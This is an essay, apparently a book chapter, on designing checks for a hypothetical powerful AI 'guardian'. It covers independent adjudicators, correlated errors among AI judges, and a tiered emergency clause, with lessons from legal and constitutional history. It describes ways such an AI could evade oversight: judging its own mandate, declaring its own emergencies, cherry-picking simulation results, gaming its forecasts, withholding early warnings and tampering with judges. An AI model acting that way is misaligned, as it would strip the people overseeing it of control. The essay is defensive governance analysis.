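Suppose Ruth misses her monthly visit to the complaint booth, and the guardian concludes that the elders have locked her in. If the guardian also decides whether they have broken the rules, how to respond and whether its mandate lets it force the door, nobody else will review the case before it does so. The model exit clause prevents this by requiring an adjudicator's approval, but drafters must still decide who the adjudicator is and which decisions it makes.

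### Five jobs in one rescue

Freeing Ruth involves five jobs:

1. Detecting a possible breach. Someone notices that Ruth hasn't come to the booth.
2. Deciding whether a breach occurred. The elders may have locked her up, or she may be in bed with flu.
3. Ordering a remedy. The elders may have to let her go, return her papers or bring her children to a hearing.
4. Carrying out the order. If the elders refuse, someone has to open the storeroom.
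5. Ruling on whether the guardian kept to its mandate. It may have broken down the wrong door, or read the elders' letters while it was inside.

Only the guardian is strong enough to carry out an order against a community that resists. It can also help detect breaches, but if only the guardian could bring cases, the adjudicator would never hear about the guardian's own misconduct. Ruth and the elders therefore both need a way to contact the adjudicator directly.

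The adjudicator should decide whether a breach occurred, choose the remedy and review the guardian's conduct. Judges who approved a raid should not review it, since they would have a reason to find that it went well.

### Nobody should judge their own case

In 1606, London's College of Physicians fined Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence, and jailed him when he carried on. The college kept half of each fine. Sir Edward Coke, the judge who ruled for Bonham in 1610, objected that the college's officials were judging a dispute to which they were a party. Lawyers still cite the case for the maxim that nobody may judge their own cause. The usual reason, given by James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), is that a man's interest would certainly bias his judgement and might corrupt his integrity.

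A guardian that judges its own work may have an interest in the result, even though it doesn't keep the fines. If its engineers grade it on whether it followed the listed steps, it gets a better grade by finding that it did. Even a guardian with no interest in the result would be checking for mistakes with the same abilities that produced them. If it misread a record and took an inhabited house for an empty one, it may well misread the record again.

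In *Federalist 47* (1788), Madison called it "the very definition of tyranny" for the same hands to hold all legislative, executive and judicial power, even if the people had elected them. But he didn't think the branches had to be completely separate. As *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* explains, he tried to show that even Montesquieu, the French philosopher most associated with the separation of powers, had not required that.

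Sharing power among many people doesn't help if they all belong to one body. Federalist 48, reprinted in *The Federalist Papers*, quotes Thomas Jefferson's complaint that Virginia's legislature had ended up with all the powers of government. He didn't think it helped that many people exercised these powers instead of one. By the same reasoning, running the guardian on a thousand computers does not divide its power.

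Madison also doubted that written boundaries would keep the branches apart. In *Federalist, no. 51*, he relies instead on the government's structure. Each branch should have a will of its own and as little say as possible in appointing the others. He writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," so the members of each branch need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment.

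The rule about appointments applies easily to a guardian, which should have no part in choosing, paying or training its adjudicators. The rule about ambition is harder to apply if the adjudicator is an AI. A human judge has a motive to stop the guardian from taking over her decisions, because she would lose a job she values. An AI judge has no such motive unless its engineers give it one, and they would then have built an AI that wants to protect its own power, which they were trying to avoid.

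### Agencies that prosecute and judge

Many American agencies investigate people, bring charges against them and then decide the case. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions, and planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The justices allowed the hearing because they presumed that the board's members were honest, and pointed out that a judge who signs an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial. To win, Larkin would have had to show an unacceptable risk that the board was biased or had already made up its mind.

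Combining the jobs has advantages. The people who investigate doctors learn a lot about medicine, and a small board costs less than a board and a court. But in Wisconsin, a doctor who lost before the board could appeal to ordinary judges, whom the board did not control. A guardian that judged its own cases without any possibility of appeal would lack the safeguard that made Wisconsin's arrangement tolerable.

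Since 1946, Congress has also barred federal agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it, although the law exempts the heads of the agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, accused hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. An in-house judge found against him, and the Commission, which had authorised the case, upheld the decision and imposed a $300,000 penalty.

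In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that people whom the SEC wants to fine for fraud have a constitutional right to a jury trial. The Court did not overrule *Withrow*, so agencies may still combine the two roles in many other cases. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, cited Wall Street Journal figures showing that the SEC had won about 90 percent of contested cases before its own judges and 69 percent in court. The SEC chose where to bring each case and may have kept the easier ones for its own judges, so the gap doesn't prove that they were biased.

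In 2022 the SEC disclosed that its enforcement staff had been able to open memos written for the officials deciding cases, including Jarkesy's. The SEC said this had not affected the decisions in his case, but the next year it dismissed 42 pending cases. Two AI systems with separate names and instructions could share a database in the same way, so engineers should keep the adjudicator's records on machines that the guardian cannot reach.

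### Who decides how far the mandate reaches

Somebody must also decide which disputes the adjudicator may hear. In 1993, the United Nations Security Council set up a tribunal to try war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Its first defendant, a Bosnian Serb named Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court, so the tribunal had no right to try him. The trial judges said they could not review the Council's decision. In October 1995, the appeals judges held that they could, because every court has the power to determine its own jurisdiction, known as *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*.

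The appeals judges then ruled that the Council had acted lawfully. The opposite ruling would have abolished their jobs. In the same decision, they read a clause about the "laws or customs of war" as covering civil wars as well as wars between states. They may have been right on both points, but each ruling preserved or enlarged their authority.

Courts need the power to decide whether they have jurisdiction. Without it, any defendant could stop a trial by disputing jurisdiction, since nobody could rule on the objection. The power was also fairly safe for this tribunal to hold, because the tribunal had no police force and relied on governments and foreign troops to arrest people.

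The guardian has no such dependence. If it could decide its own competence, every limit in its mandate would mean whatever the guardian thought it meant. For example, the exit clause lets the guardian restrain anyone who physically blocks the way. If the guardian had the final say on what that phrase means, it could decide that the phrase covers an elder who might block the road next month, and lock him up until then.

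An adjudicator with this power may also enlarge its authority, although it can't enforce its rulings by itself. Commercial arbitration offers a partial remedy. Under a UN model law that many countries have adopted, arbitrators rule first on whether they may hear a case, and a party who disagrees has thirty days to ask a court to decide. The mandate could similarly let the elders appeal on jurisdiction to a second body that the communities appoint. The mandate should say which body's ruling is final, to avoid a stand-off like the one between Germany's constitutional court and the EU's Court of Justice over bond purchases.

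### One system to decide, one to check and one to act

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests that the guardian could consist of three AI systems: one to decide what to do, one to verify that this is within the guardian's limits, and one to do it. One of his readers argued that some such division would be necessary because training an AI to be a good night watchman would probably give it other values as well, so nobody could trust it to be politically neutral. But a checker with similar training may have the same extra values.

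Suppose the deciding system makes 10,000 proposals a year, and 200 of them are wrongful. If the checker misses 5 percent of wrongful proposals and its mistakes are unrelated to the deciding system's, it lets through 10. If it instead shares 60 percent of the deciding system's errors, it lets through 120, twelve times as many.

Engineers could easily mistake the worse checker for the better one. If they tested the worse checker on wrongful proposals that people had invented, it might catch 95 percent of them, because those proposals would not contain the mistakes that both systems tend to make.

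Neyman's acting system adds no protection if it does whatever the checker approves. It would add some if part of it were too simple to share the other systems' misunderstandings. For example, the robots' door-breaking tools could stay locked until they received the adjudicator's digital signature for a specific building and day.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Current AI models could realistically share 60 percent of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs where the researchers already had a trusted answer, the models were right 92 percent of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. At that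 accuracy, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if their errors were unrelated.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, researchers estimate how many independent judges they are worth with this formula:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8 independent ones.

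In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to judge, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On each of three datasets, the panel was equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. On one dataset, the panel was right 72 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

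Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible lead on one dataset. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, estimates that its 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, yet that panel beat every individual judge. A second AI opinion can therefore be useful, but drafters shouldn't treat a unanimous vote by nine AI judges as almost certainly correct.

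Two studies from 2025 suggest that the problem is general. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to about 12,000. When two models in the group of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. In the group of 349, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. These percentages show that models share particular misconceptions, but not how many of one model's errors another would miss, because they cover only questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

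Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their measure, in its simplest form, is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most there could be:

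κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models matched on 91 percent of questions, κ would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answers the models prefer and how confident they are. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This was partly because the similar models were more accurate, but a moderate correlation remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A checker that resembled the guardian might therefore be lenient towards it without planning to collude.

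Drafters could look for a checker as different as possible from the guardian. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small, freely available ones, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. By the same arithmetic, a small model would still miss a little under half of a leading model's errors. It would also object to about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, and any of those decisions might concern somebody like Ruth, waiting in a storeroom.

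All of this evidence comes from answering questions or grading answers, and none of it covers approving raids. Shared errors might be rarer when the task has a short checklist and more common when both systems rely on the same faulty record. The engineers would have to measure shared errors using the guardian's real mistakes.

### Human judges, AI judges and mixed panels

Human judges can work quickly too, although speed is usually why people favour AI judges. In a 2013 case about drunk driving, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that police in one Kansas county could email a judge's iPad and receive a signed warrant in under fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes is fast enough for Ruth, but an attack that will happen within minutes needs an emergency clause.

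Human judges can also cope with a large number of cases. A judge who works 1,600 hours a year and spends two hours on each request can handle 800 requests a year. If the guardian asks to enter 10,000 buildings a year, thirteen judges would be enough. A million requests would need 1,250 judges, and Germany alone has more than 20,000.

Judges would find the evidence hard to follow, because a request from the guardian might rest on months of booth records and sensor logs that no person could read. A judge who sees only the guardian's summary can approve a bad request in good faith. The US surveillance court, which usually hears only from the government, approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. The adjudicator therefore needs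 its own investigators and someone whose job is to argue against the guardian's requests.

An AI judge could read all the logs, but it might get the law wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than a thousand questions that legal experts had checked. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 90.5 percent, and a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3 percent. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87 percent of them picked the same wrong option. In the written answers, only 53 percent of the legal rules the models cited were correct. Most of the rest were real rules that did not support the point.

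The models had no internet access, and some questions depended on documents or rulings they had never seen. An AI judge given the whole mandate would presumably do better. But Manrique and colleagues also found that how relevant an answer sounded was almost unrelated to whether it was correct, so people in a remote community would have trouble telling a good AI ruling from a bad one.

Human judges can be bribed or threatened, and a judge who grew up in a strict sect may be too hard or too soft on Ruth's elders. An AI judge has no family to threaten, but its developer controls its training, and a guardian skilled at breaking into computers might alter the judge. Human judges' errors are probably also less alike than AI judges' errors. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. But that estimate treats the labellers as interchangeable,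 and judges who attended the same law schools and discuss their cases may be less independent than the labellers.

A human judge doesn't have to be very good to improve on an AI that shares the guardian's errors. Suppose she misses 20 percent of each kind of wrongful proposal. She lets through 40 of the 200, while the AI checker lets through 120. If both must approve and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, 24 get through.

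This makes a mixed panel attractive, but only if the human judge makes her own decision. Reading the AI's recommendation may lead her to adopt its mistakes, so she should record her own view first and use a different AI system to search the logs. Requiring both the judge and the AI to approve will also block more rescues that are justified, so Ruth should be able to appeal a refusal. A sensible division would let an AI checker block a proposal until a human panel had reviewed it, but never authorise force by itself.

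### Asking an imaginary panel

No mandate will cover every case. If a community quarantines a member who wants to leave, and the quarantine may not be medically necessary, someone has to decide whether it counts as stopping her from leaving. A court could decide, but one of Neyman's alternatives was for the guardian to simulate a panel.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes ways to consult the drafters long after they have died. If scientists learn to copy a human mind onto a computer, later generations could ask the copies. Otherwise, AI systems could discuss hundreds of difficult cases with the drafters while they are alive, store a huge amount of information about the drafters, and later predict what they would have thought. The paper contrasts this with the Bible, whose writers recorded too little of their views for anyone now to determine what they would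 have said about moral problems created by new technology.

The paper is mainly about whether institutions could preserve their goals for millions of years, not whether they should. To prevent a stored mind's values from drifting, an institution could restart it from the original copy for each hard question. It could also brief several copies in different ways, let them discuss the question and take a majority vote. The paper claims only that voting removes drift that is effectively random. If every copy started with the same misunderstanding, voting probably wouldn't correct it.

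A simulated panel is attractive because it is fast, costs little and can't be bribed. But if the guardian runs the simulation, it is deciding its own competence again. It chooses what to tell the panel about the quarantine, and small changes in that briefing might change the ruling. It could also run the simulation many times and report the ruling it preferred. A separate institution could run the simulation instead, but that institution would then be the adjudicator, and people would need a reason to trust it.

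The drafters may also have had no common view. Treaties often contain vague words because the parties disagreed and wanted to sign anyway. If half the drafters would have allowed the quarantine and half would have forbidden it, a simulation that produced an agreement between them would create new law.

Even an accurate simulation might give the wrong people authority. Perfect simulations of the American Constitution's drafters might have kept defending their bargain over the slave trade long after most people rejected it. Living judges can hear from the people a ruling affects, change their minds and retire.

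Predicting what people would agree to is different from getting their agreement. The guardian was 95 percent sure that Daniel would choose to leave his valley, but the exit clause still required it to wait for him to ask. For a similar reason, a community can object if the guardian breaks down its gate because an imaginary panel would have approved.

Simulations could still be useful as forecasts. Before asking to enter a building, the guardian could predict how the adjudicator would rule and drop requests it expected to lose. The adjudicator could check these forecasts against its real decisions, including those on a random sample of the dropped requests. Without that sample, the guardian could make its forecasts look accurate by dropping every difficult case, and nobody would find out how many people it had left behind.

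## Writing the emergency clause

Suppose a laboratory in a town is studying a germ that spreads like measles and kills a third of the people it infects. The guardian learns that the building's air filters have failed. Nobody in the town has attacked anyone or stopped anyone from leaving, and the mandate has no article on accidents. The guardian can call the mayor but has no power to seal the building.

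An emergency clause would temporarily widen the guardian's powers when a danger like this arises. But if the clause lets the guardian do whatever is necessary whenever it finds that a catastrophe is near, the guardian could remove every other limit in the mandate by announcing that one is near. For example, it could search all of Ruth's community after reporting a suspicious smell in the schoolhouse.

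### Schmitt on the exception

In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no law can specify in advance every emergency or the response it will require, so somebody must decide when the normal rules stop applying, and that person stands above the rules regardless of the constitution. Schmitt later joined the Nazi Party. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) wants to reclaim the idea of emergency powers from Schmitt because Schmitt used it to attack liberal democracy.

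Drafters can still use Schmitt's claim to test a draft by asking who decides when an emergency begins, what it permits and when it ends. If the guardian decides all three, the rest of the mandate does not bind it. But the draft can assign these decisions to different bodies and have the emergency powers expire automatically on a fixed date. The guardian might ignore the other bodies, but it might equally ignore any other limit in the mandate.

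### Why expected harm sets no limit

One tempting clause would let the guardian exceed its ordinary powers whenever this would prevent more deaths than it caused, with each possible death weighted by its probability. Safety engineers often weigh risks this way. But consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing all ten billion people in the world:

1/1,000,000 × 10,000,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

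Suppose the guardian thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a chemistry student in a valley of 3,000 people will discover the cheap doomsday weapon of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. By this arithmetic, the guardian could kill everyone in the valley and claim to have saved 7,000 lives. Imposing a curfew, searching every house or removing every child would be even easier to justify.

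Nobody could check the guardian's estimate, because you would need to observe millions of similar students to distinguish a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion danger. The smaller danger would amount to only ten expected deaths. If the guardian also counted people who might live in the future, even smaller probabilities would be enough. With ten thousand trillion future people at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction again comes to 10,000 expected deaths.

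A defender of the clause could reply that drastic action is risky too, because destroying the valley might start a war that kills everyone. But then the decision depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, both of which the guardian estimated itself.

Expected harm is a sensible guide to some decisions, such as how much to spend on vaccines against unlikely pandemics. It fails as a limit on power because it permits anything once the stakes are high enough. An emergency clause needs a trigger that other people can observe, such as a missile in flight. A 1 percent chance of killing everybody amounts to 100 million expected deaths, but if the danger is months away, there is time to vote on it.

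### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had an emergency office with strict limits. Ackerman explains that in a crisis the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. Neither could appoint himself. The dictator served for at most six months, and his term could not be renewed. He had vast military and police powers, but depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. Rost adds that he had to preserve the constitution and could not alter it. Cincinnatus, the most famous dictator, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days in 458 BC and resigned.

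About ninety men served as Roman dictator over three hundred years, and according to Ackerman none of them broke the six-month rule. He thinks requiring consuls to appoint somebody else discouraged false emergencies, since a consul who declared one handed over power. A guardian that could declare its own emergency would have the opposite incentive.

The limits failed in the first century BC, when Sulla and then Julius Caesar revived the title after winning civil wars. Both rejected the six-month limit and changed the constitution, and each had an army that nobody in Rome could defeat. Rost points out that the earlier dictators were not so much stronger than everyone else, and that they lived among people who could punish them for staying on. The guardian's strength relative to everyone else is closer to Sulla's than to Cincinnatus's.

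Ackerman would not copy the Roman system today because it would be odd to replace a leader like Churchill just when a country needed him most. A mandate can avoid this problem by letting the guardian act in an emergency but having someone else declare it.

### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the elected president take the measures necessary to restore public order if it was seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty and free speech. He had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, which could cancel his measures by a simple majority.

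In July 1930 the Reichstag voted to cancel a decree that imposed the chancellor's budget. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, as another article allowed, and issued a new version of the decree before the next Reichstag could meet. In 1932 he issued about sixty emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws. After a fire at the Reichstag building in February 1933, he signed a decree that suspended all seven rights. Hitler's government used it to imprison opponents, and it remained in force until 1945.

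The wording of Article 48 of the Weimar constitution was too loose, since almost any political deadlock can endanger public order. The check on the president was also too weak, because he could dissolve the Reichstag, which was supposed to stop him. A tighter article might not have saved a republic with mass unemployment and large parties that wanted to abolish it. Hindenburg's predecessor, Friedrich Ebert, used the article more than a hundred times, partly against attempted coups, without ending democracy. But a clause that is safe only when someone like Ebert uses it is a poor model for an AI that nobody can vote out.

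### American emergencies that don't end

In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States was still formally under four outdated states of emergency. As Becky Little recounts, the oldest was a banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the Act, a new emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it.

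US presidents usually renew national emergencies that would otherwise expire after a year. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, and its notes suggest that about fifty were still in force. The oldest of these dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's property. Most of the others impose sanctions on foreign governments or individuals, so few Americans notice them. A yearly expiry date does little to limit emergency powers when the person who holds them can renew them by signing a notice.

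The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, according to Diamond (2026) in *One Emergency After Another*. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a president's veto. In 2019, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, both chambers voted to end an emergency at the southern border, but President Trump vetoed their resolution. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, with a resolution that President Biden signed.

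American law has never defined "emergency", as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* notes. Declaring one gives the president powers scattered across many other laws. Diamond counts nearly a hundred provisions that presidents can use with no meaningful restriction beyond having to declare an emergency, which he argues invites abuse. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy. Federal agencies have used the declaration to keep coal plants open, while the administration has tried to block wind farms.

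Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, similarly describes the temptation to exploit crises or invent them. She notes that in the United States these powers come mainly from Congress rather than the Constitution, so Congress could in principle rewrite them, though the president can veto the changes.

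### The tariff ruling

The Supreme Court did limit one of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, in 2026. Hickey (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs* that Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and claimed that the Act let him respond with tariffs. On 20 February, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* and a companion case that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) reports that the Court upheld a lower court's decision against two sets of tariffs. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that the Court sent *Learning Resources* back for dismissal because the court that first heard it lacked jurisdiction.

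The ruling affected more than $130 billion that the government had already collected, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours, however, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another statute, which caps such tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling left the emergency declarations in place, and on 24 March Trump renewed the trade emergency for another year.

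Judges seem more willing to decide what an emergency power covers than whether an emergency exists. Diamond notes that courts often treat the second question as political and decline to answer it. A guardian's mandate should therefore list the powers that come with each kind of emergency and expressly require the adjudicator to rule on both questions.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposes making an emergency harder to renew the longer it lasts. His "supermajoritarian escalator" has these steps:

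- The government may act alone for one week, or two at most if the legislature is not in session.
- A simple majority of the legislature may then extend the emergency for two or three months.
- Another two months require 60 percent.
- The next two months require 70 percent.
- Every later extension requires 80 percent.

After about seven months, a little over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency. Ackerman expects a government to use its powers more gently if it knows it will soon need its opponents' votes. Each renewal also forces a public debate about whether the emergency is still necessary. He contrasts this with Israel, where parliament can renew an emergency every year by a simple majority and an official state of emergency has been in force since the country's creation.

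The escalator would suit a framework of many communities. If 100 communities had one vote each, 41 could block an extension that required 60 percent, and 21 could block one that required 80 percent. But emergency powers may target a much smaller group. If people blame an outbreak on a sect with three communities, its three votes can't block an extension, even at 80 percent. Ackerman concedes that the escalator protects some minorities better than others. A mandate would also need a list of actions that no majority can permit.

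He also designed it for terrorist attacks, which he thinks can terrify a democracy without threatening its survival. In his view, the main purpose of emergency powers is to reassure the public that the government is preventing a second attack. If a danger could kill everyone, letting 21 communities end the response would be much harder to accept.

### Do emergency constitutions help?

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared emergency provisions across countries. About nine in ten constitutions contain them. After allowing for the severity of natural disasters, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. The effect was worse where an emergency was easier to declare. Provisions that worked as intended should have had the opposite effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that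 governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

This result counts against the assumption that an enforcer with more emergency powers will save more people, but it doesn't prove that the provisions caused deaths. A country with a weak civil service might both write generous emergency powers and rescue people badly. Governments also differ from an AI enforcer that could put out a fire by itself.

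### Higgs's ratchet

A real emergency can leave the enforcer more powerful even after it ends. The economic historian Robert Higgs described this ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). A government takes on new powers in a crisis and gives up some of them afterwards, but keeps more than it would have had without the crisis. For example, the top rate of American income tax was 7 percent before the First World War, 77 percent in 1918 and about 25 percent in the late 1920s.

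Higgs thought crises also change what people consider normal. Officials learn to use the new powers, some businesses come to depend on them, and a later government can point to a precedent. When Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933, he relied on a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies, and Congress approved his action within days. In 1977 Congress replaced part of that law with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump used for his tariffs.

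Some emergency powers end with the emergency, as food rationing did in the United States after the Second World War. Some growth in government would also have happened without any crisis, and the same might be true of growth in a guardian's powers. But Rost gives a reason to expect a strong ratchet from a very capable AI. If it exceeds its mandate in a crisis and the intervention works, people will probably ratify what it did. The communities would find it hard to condemn a guardian that had just stopped a plague, and the next draft of the mandate might make its improvised powers permanent.

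The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have suggested that officials in an extreme emergency should openly break the law, then ask the public for forgiveness. This would avoid distorting the law with bad precedents. Ackerman objects that officials who make a virtue of lawlessness may stir up more panic and keep breaking the law. The idea suits a guardian even less, because it has no fear comparable to an official's fear of prison, and its engineers would have to train it to disregard its mandate whenever it was confident enough.

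### Dangers that move faster than a vote

Ackerman allows a government to act alone for a week or two before the legislature votes. A missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours to break into the hardest network the UK AI Security Institute had built to test it. An AI attack on power stations might be over before most communities' representatives had woken up. Human judges who take turns on duty could respond within the hour, but some attacks would be too fast even for them.

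The guardian therefore needs some power to act alone. But the need for speed justifies only measures that are useful within minutes, such as shooting down a missile. It doesn't justify registering every chemist in the world, which would take weeks.

The guardian may also be the only source of evidence of an emergency. Diamond could question Trump's energy emergency by comparing it with the administration's treatment of wind farms, but if the guardian reports that a hostile AI is hiding in the banks' computers, perhaps nobody else will be able to check. Rost raises the related problem that a vastly more capable AI may be the only one able to judge whether the measures of its own performance are any good.

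Drafters can reduce this dependence by having the communities own some of the instruments and store the raw readings where the guardian can't change them. The adjudicator can also run secret drills. Some would feed the guardian ambiguous readings to see how readily it declares an emergency. Others would send the duty judges a deliberately flawed declaration to see whether they notice the flaw. If the judges approve nine in ten flawed declarations, their approval of a real one is weak evidence that it is justified.

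Finally, a guardian that wanted more power could detect a real attack early and keep quiet until it became an emergency. After every emergency, judges who took no part in it should therefore examine what the guardian knew and when.

### A clause in three tiers

The clause below matches the guardian's powers to how long others have had to check its claims. The durations are illustrative, like those in the exit clause.

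| | Minutes | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Instruments with two different owners detect a listed event: a missile in flight, a listed germ outside its laboratory, or software that is shutting off power or water | The event or its effects continue, or the judges find an equally urgent danger that is not on the list | The danger will last more than a week |
| Who declares | The guardian | Three judges on duty | An assembly of all the communities |
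| Who confirms | Two of the duty judges, within an hour | A council that the communities elect, within a day, using its own investigators | Judges who took no part in the earlier tiers |
| What the guardian may do | Destroy the missile, seal a building or road, or disconnect a network | Continue these measures, search the affected site and quarantine people exposed to the germ | Use only the powers that the assembly names |
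| When it ends | After an hour, unless the judges confirm | After seven days, without renewal | After 60 days, unless 60 percent renew it, then 70, then 80. It always ends after a year |

Some things remain forbidden in every tier, even if the whole assembly wants them:

1. The guardian may not change the mandate, choose judges or postpone a vote.
2. It may not resist an order to stop, copy itself or build new kinds of weapons.
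3. It may not kill anyone deliberately, or detain people because of their beliefs or their community.
4. It may not close the complaint booths. It may delay somebody's departure only if she may have been exposed to a listed germ, and only for as long as she might become infectious.

When a tier ends, every power it granted ends too, unless the next tier has already begun. The guardian opens the roads, releases anyone in quarantine, removes its sensors and deletes any recordings that the reviewing judges don't need. Nobody may cite what it did as a precedent for reading the ordinary articles more broadly. If the communities want to keep one of the emergency powers, they must wait six months and then amend the mandate in the usual way. The delay is meant to make emergency powers less likely to become permanent, by giving people's fear and gratitude time to fade before they decide.

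The list of events doesn't cover new kinds of danger. If one appears, the guardian has to persuade the duty judges before it acts, and an hour may be too long. Drafters could add "or any similar danger" to the first tier, but then the guardian would decide what counted as similar.

Somebody might also attack the judges. If the powers lapse whenever the judges are silent, an attacker will cut their telephone lines, but if the powers continue until the judges object, the guardian gains from their silence. Germany's present constitution has a joint committee that can stand in for parliament when it cannot meet. The mandate could similarly station several panels of duty judges in different places. If none of them answers, the guardian may continue the first tier's measures for one day at most.

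### A false alarm near Ruth's community

Suppose a licensed plague laboratory stands two miles from Ruth's community. At ten past two in the morning, an air sampler outside the building detects plague. The guardian owns that sampler, but a second one owned by the communities also detects it. The guardian seals the laboratory with two technicians inside, closes the valley road and wakes the judges. An escort was due to collect Ruth at three.

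The judges can't tell whether the alarm is genuine. Both samplers give the same result, so two judges confirm the closure before the hour is up, and all three then declare the second tier. The elected council sends its own investigators and, on their first report, lets the closure stand. After 36 hours, the investigators find, using a different test, that the samplers had detected a relative of plague that lives in farm animals and usually causes nothing worse than a stomach ache. Both samplers used the same genetic test, which couldn't distinguish between the two germs.

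The road reopens and Ruth leaves a day and a half late. The technicians have spent two nights in the laboratory, and a dairy farmer has had to throw away his milk. Ackerman proposes that the government fully compensate innocent people it detains in an emergency, and the communities should do the same for everyone the closure harmed. If the guardian had been following the expected-harm clause instead, it would have counted a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak that would kill 100 million people as 100,000 expected deaths, more than enough to justify burning the valley with everyone in it.

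The false alarm also reveals a mistake in the clause. The clause requires instruments with different owners, but it should also require different methods, because instruments that use the same method can share an error, just as AI judges do.

False alarms about missiles could be deadlier. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The first tier should therefore let the guardian shoot only at things that cannot be carrying anyone, such as a ballistic missile. Before shooting at a bomber with a crew, the guardian would have to wait for the judges, who would need a separate power to authorise an exception to the ban on killing. Waiting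 would lose time in a real attack, and drafters may reasonably disagree about whether the safeguard is worth the delay.

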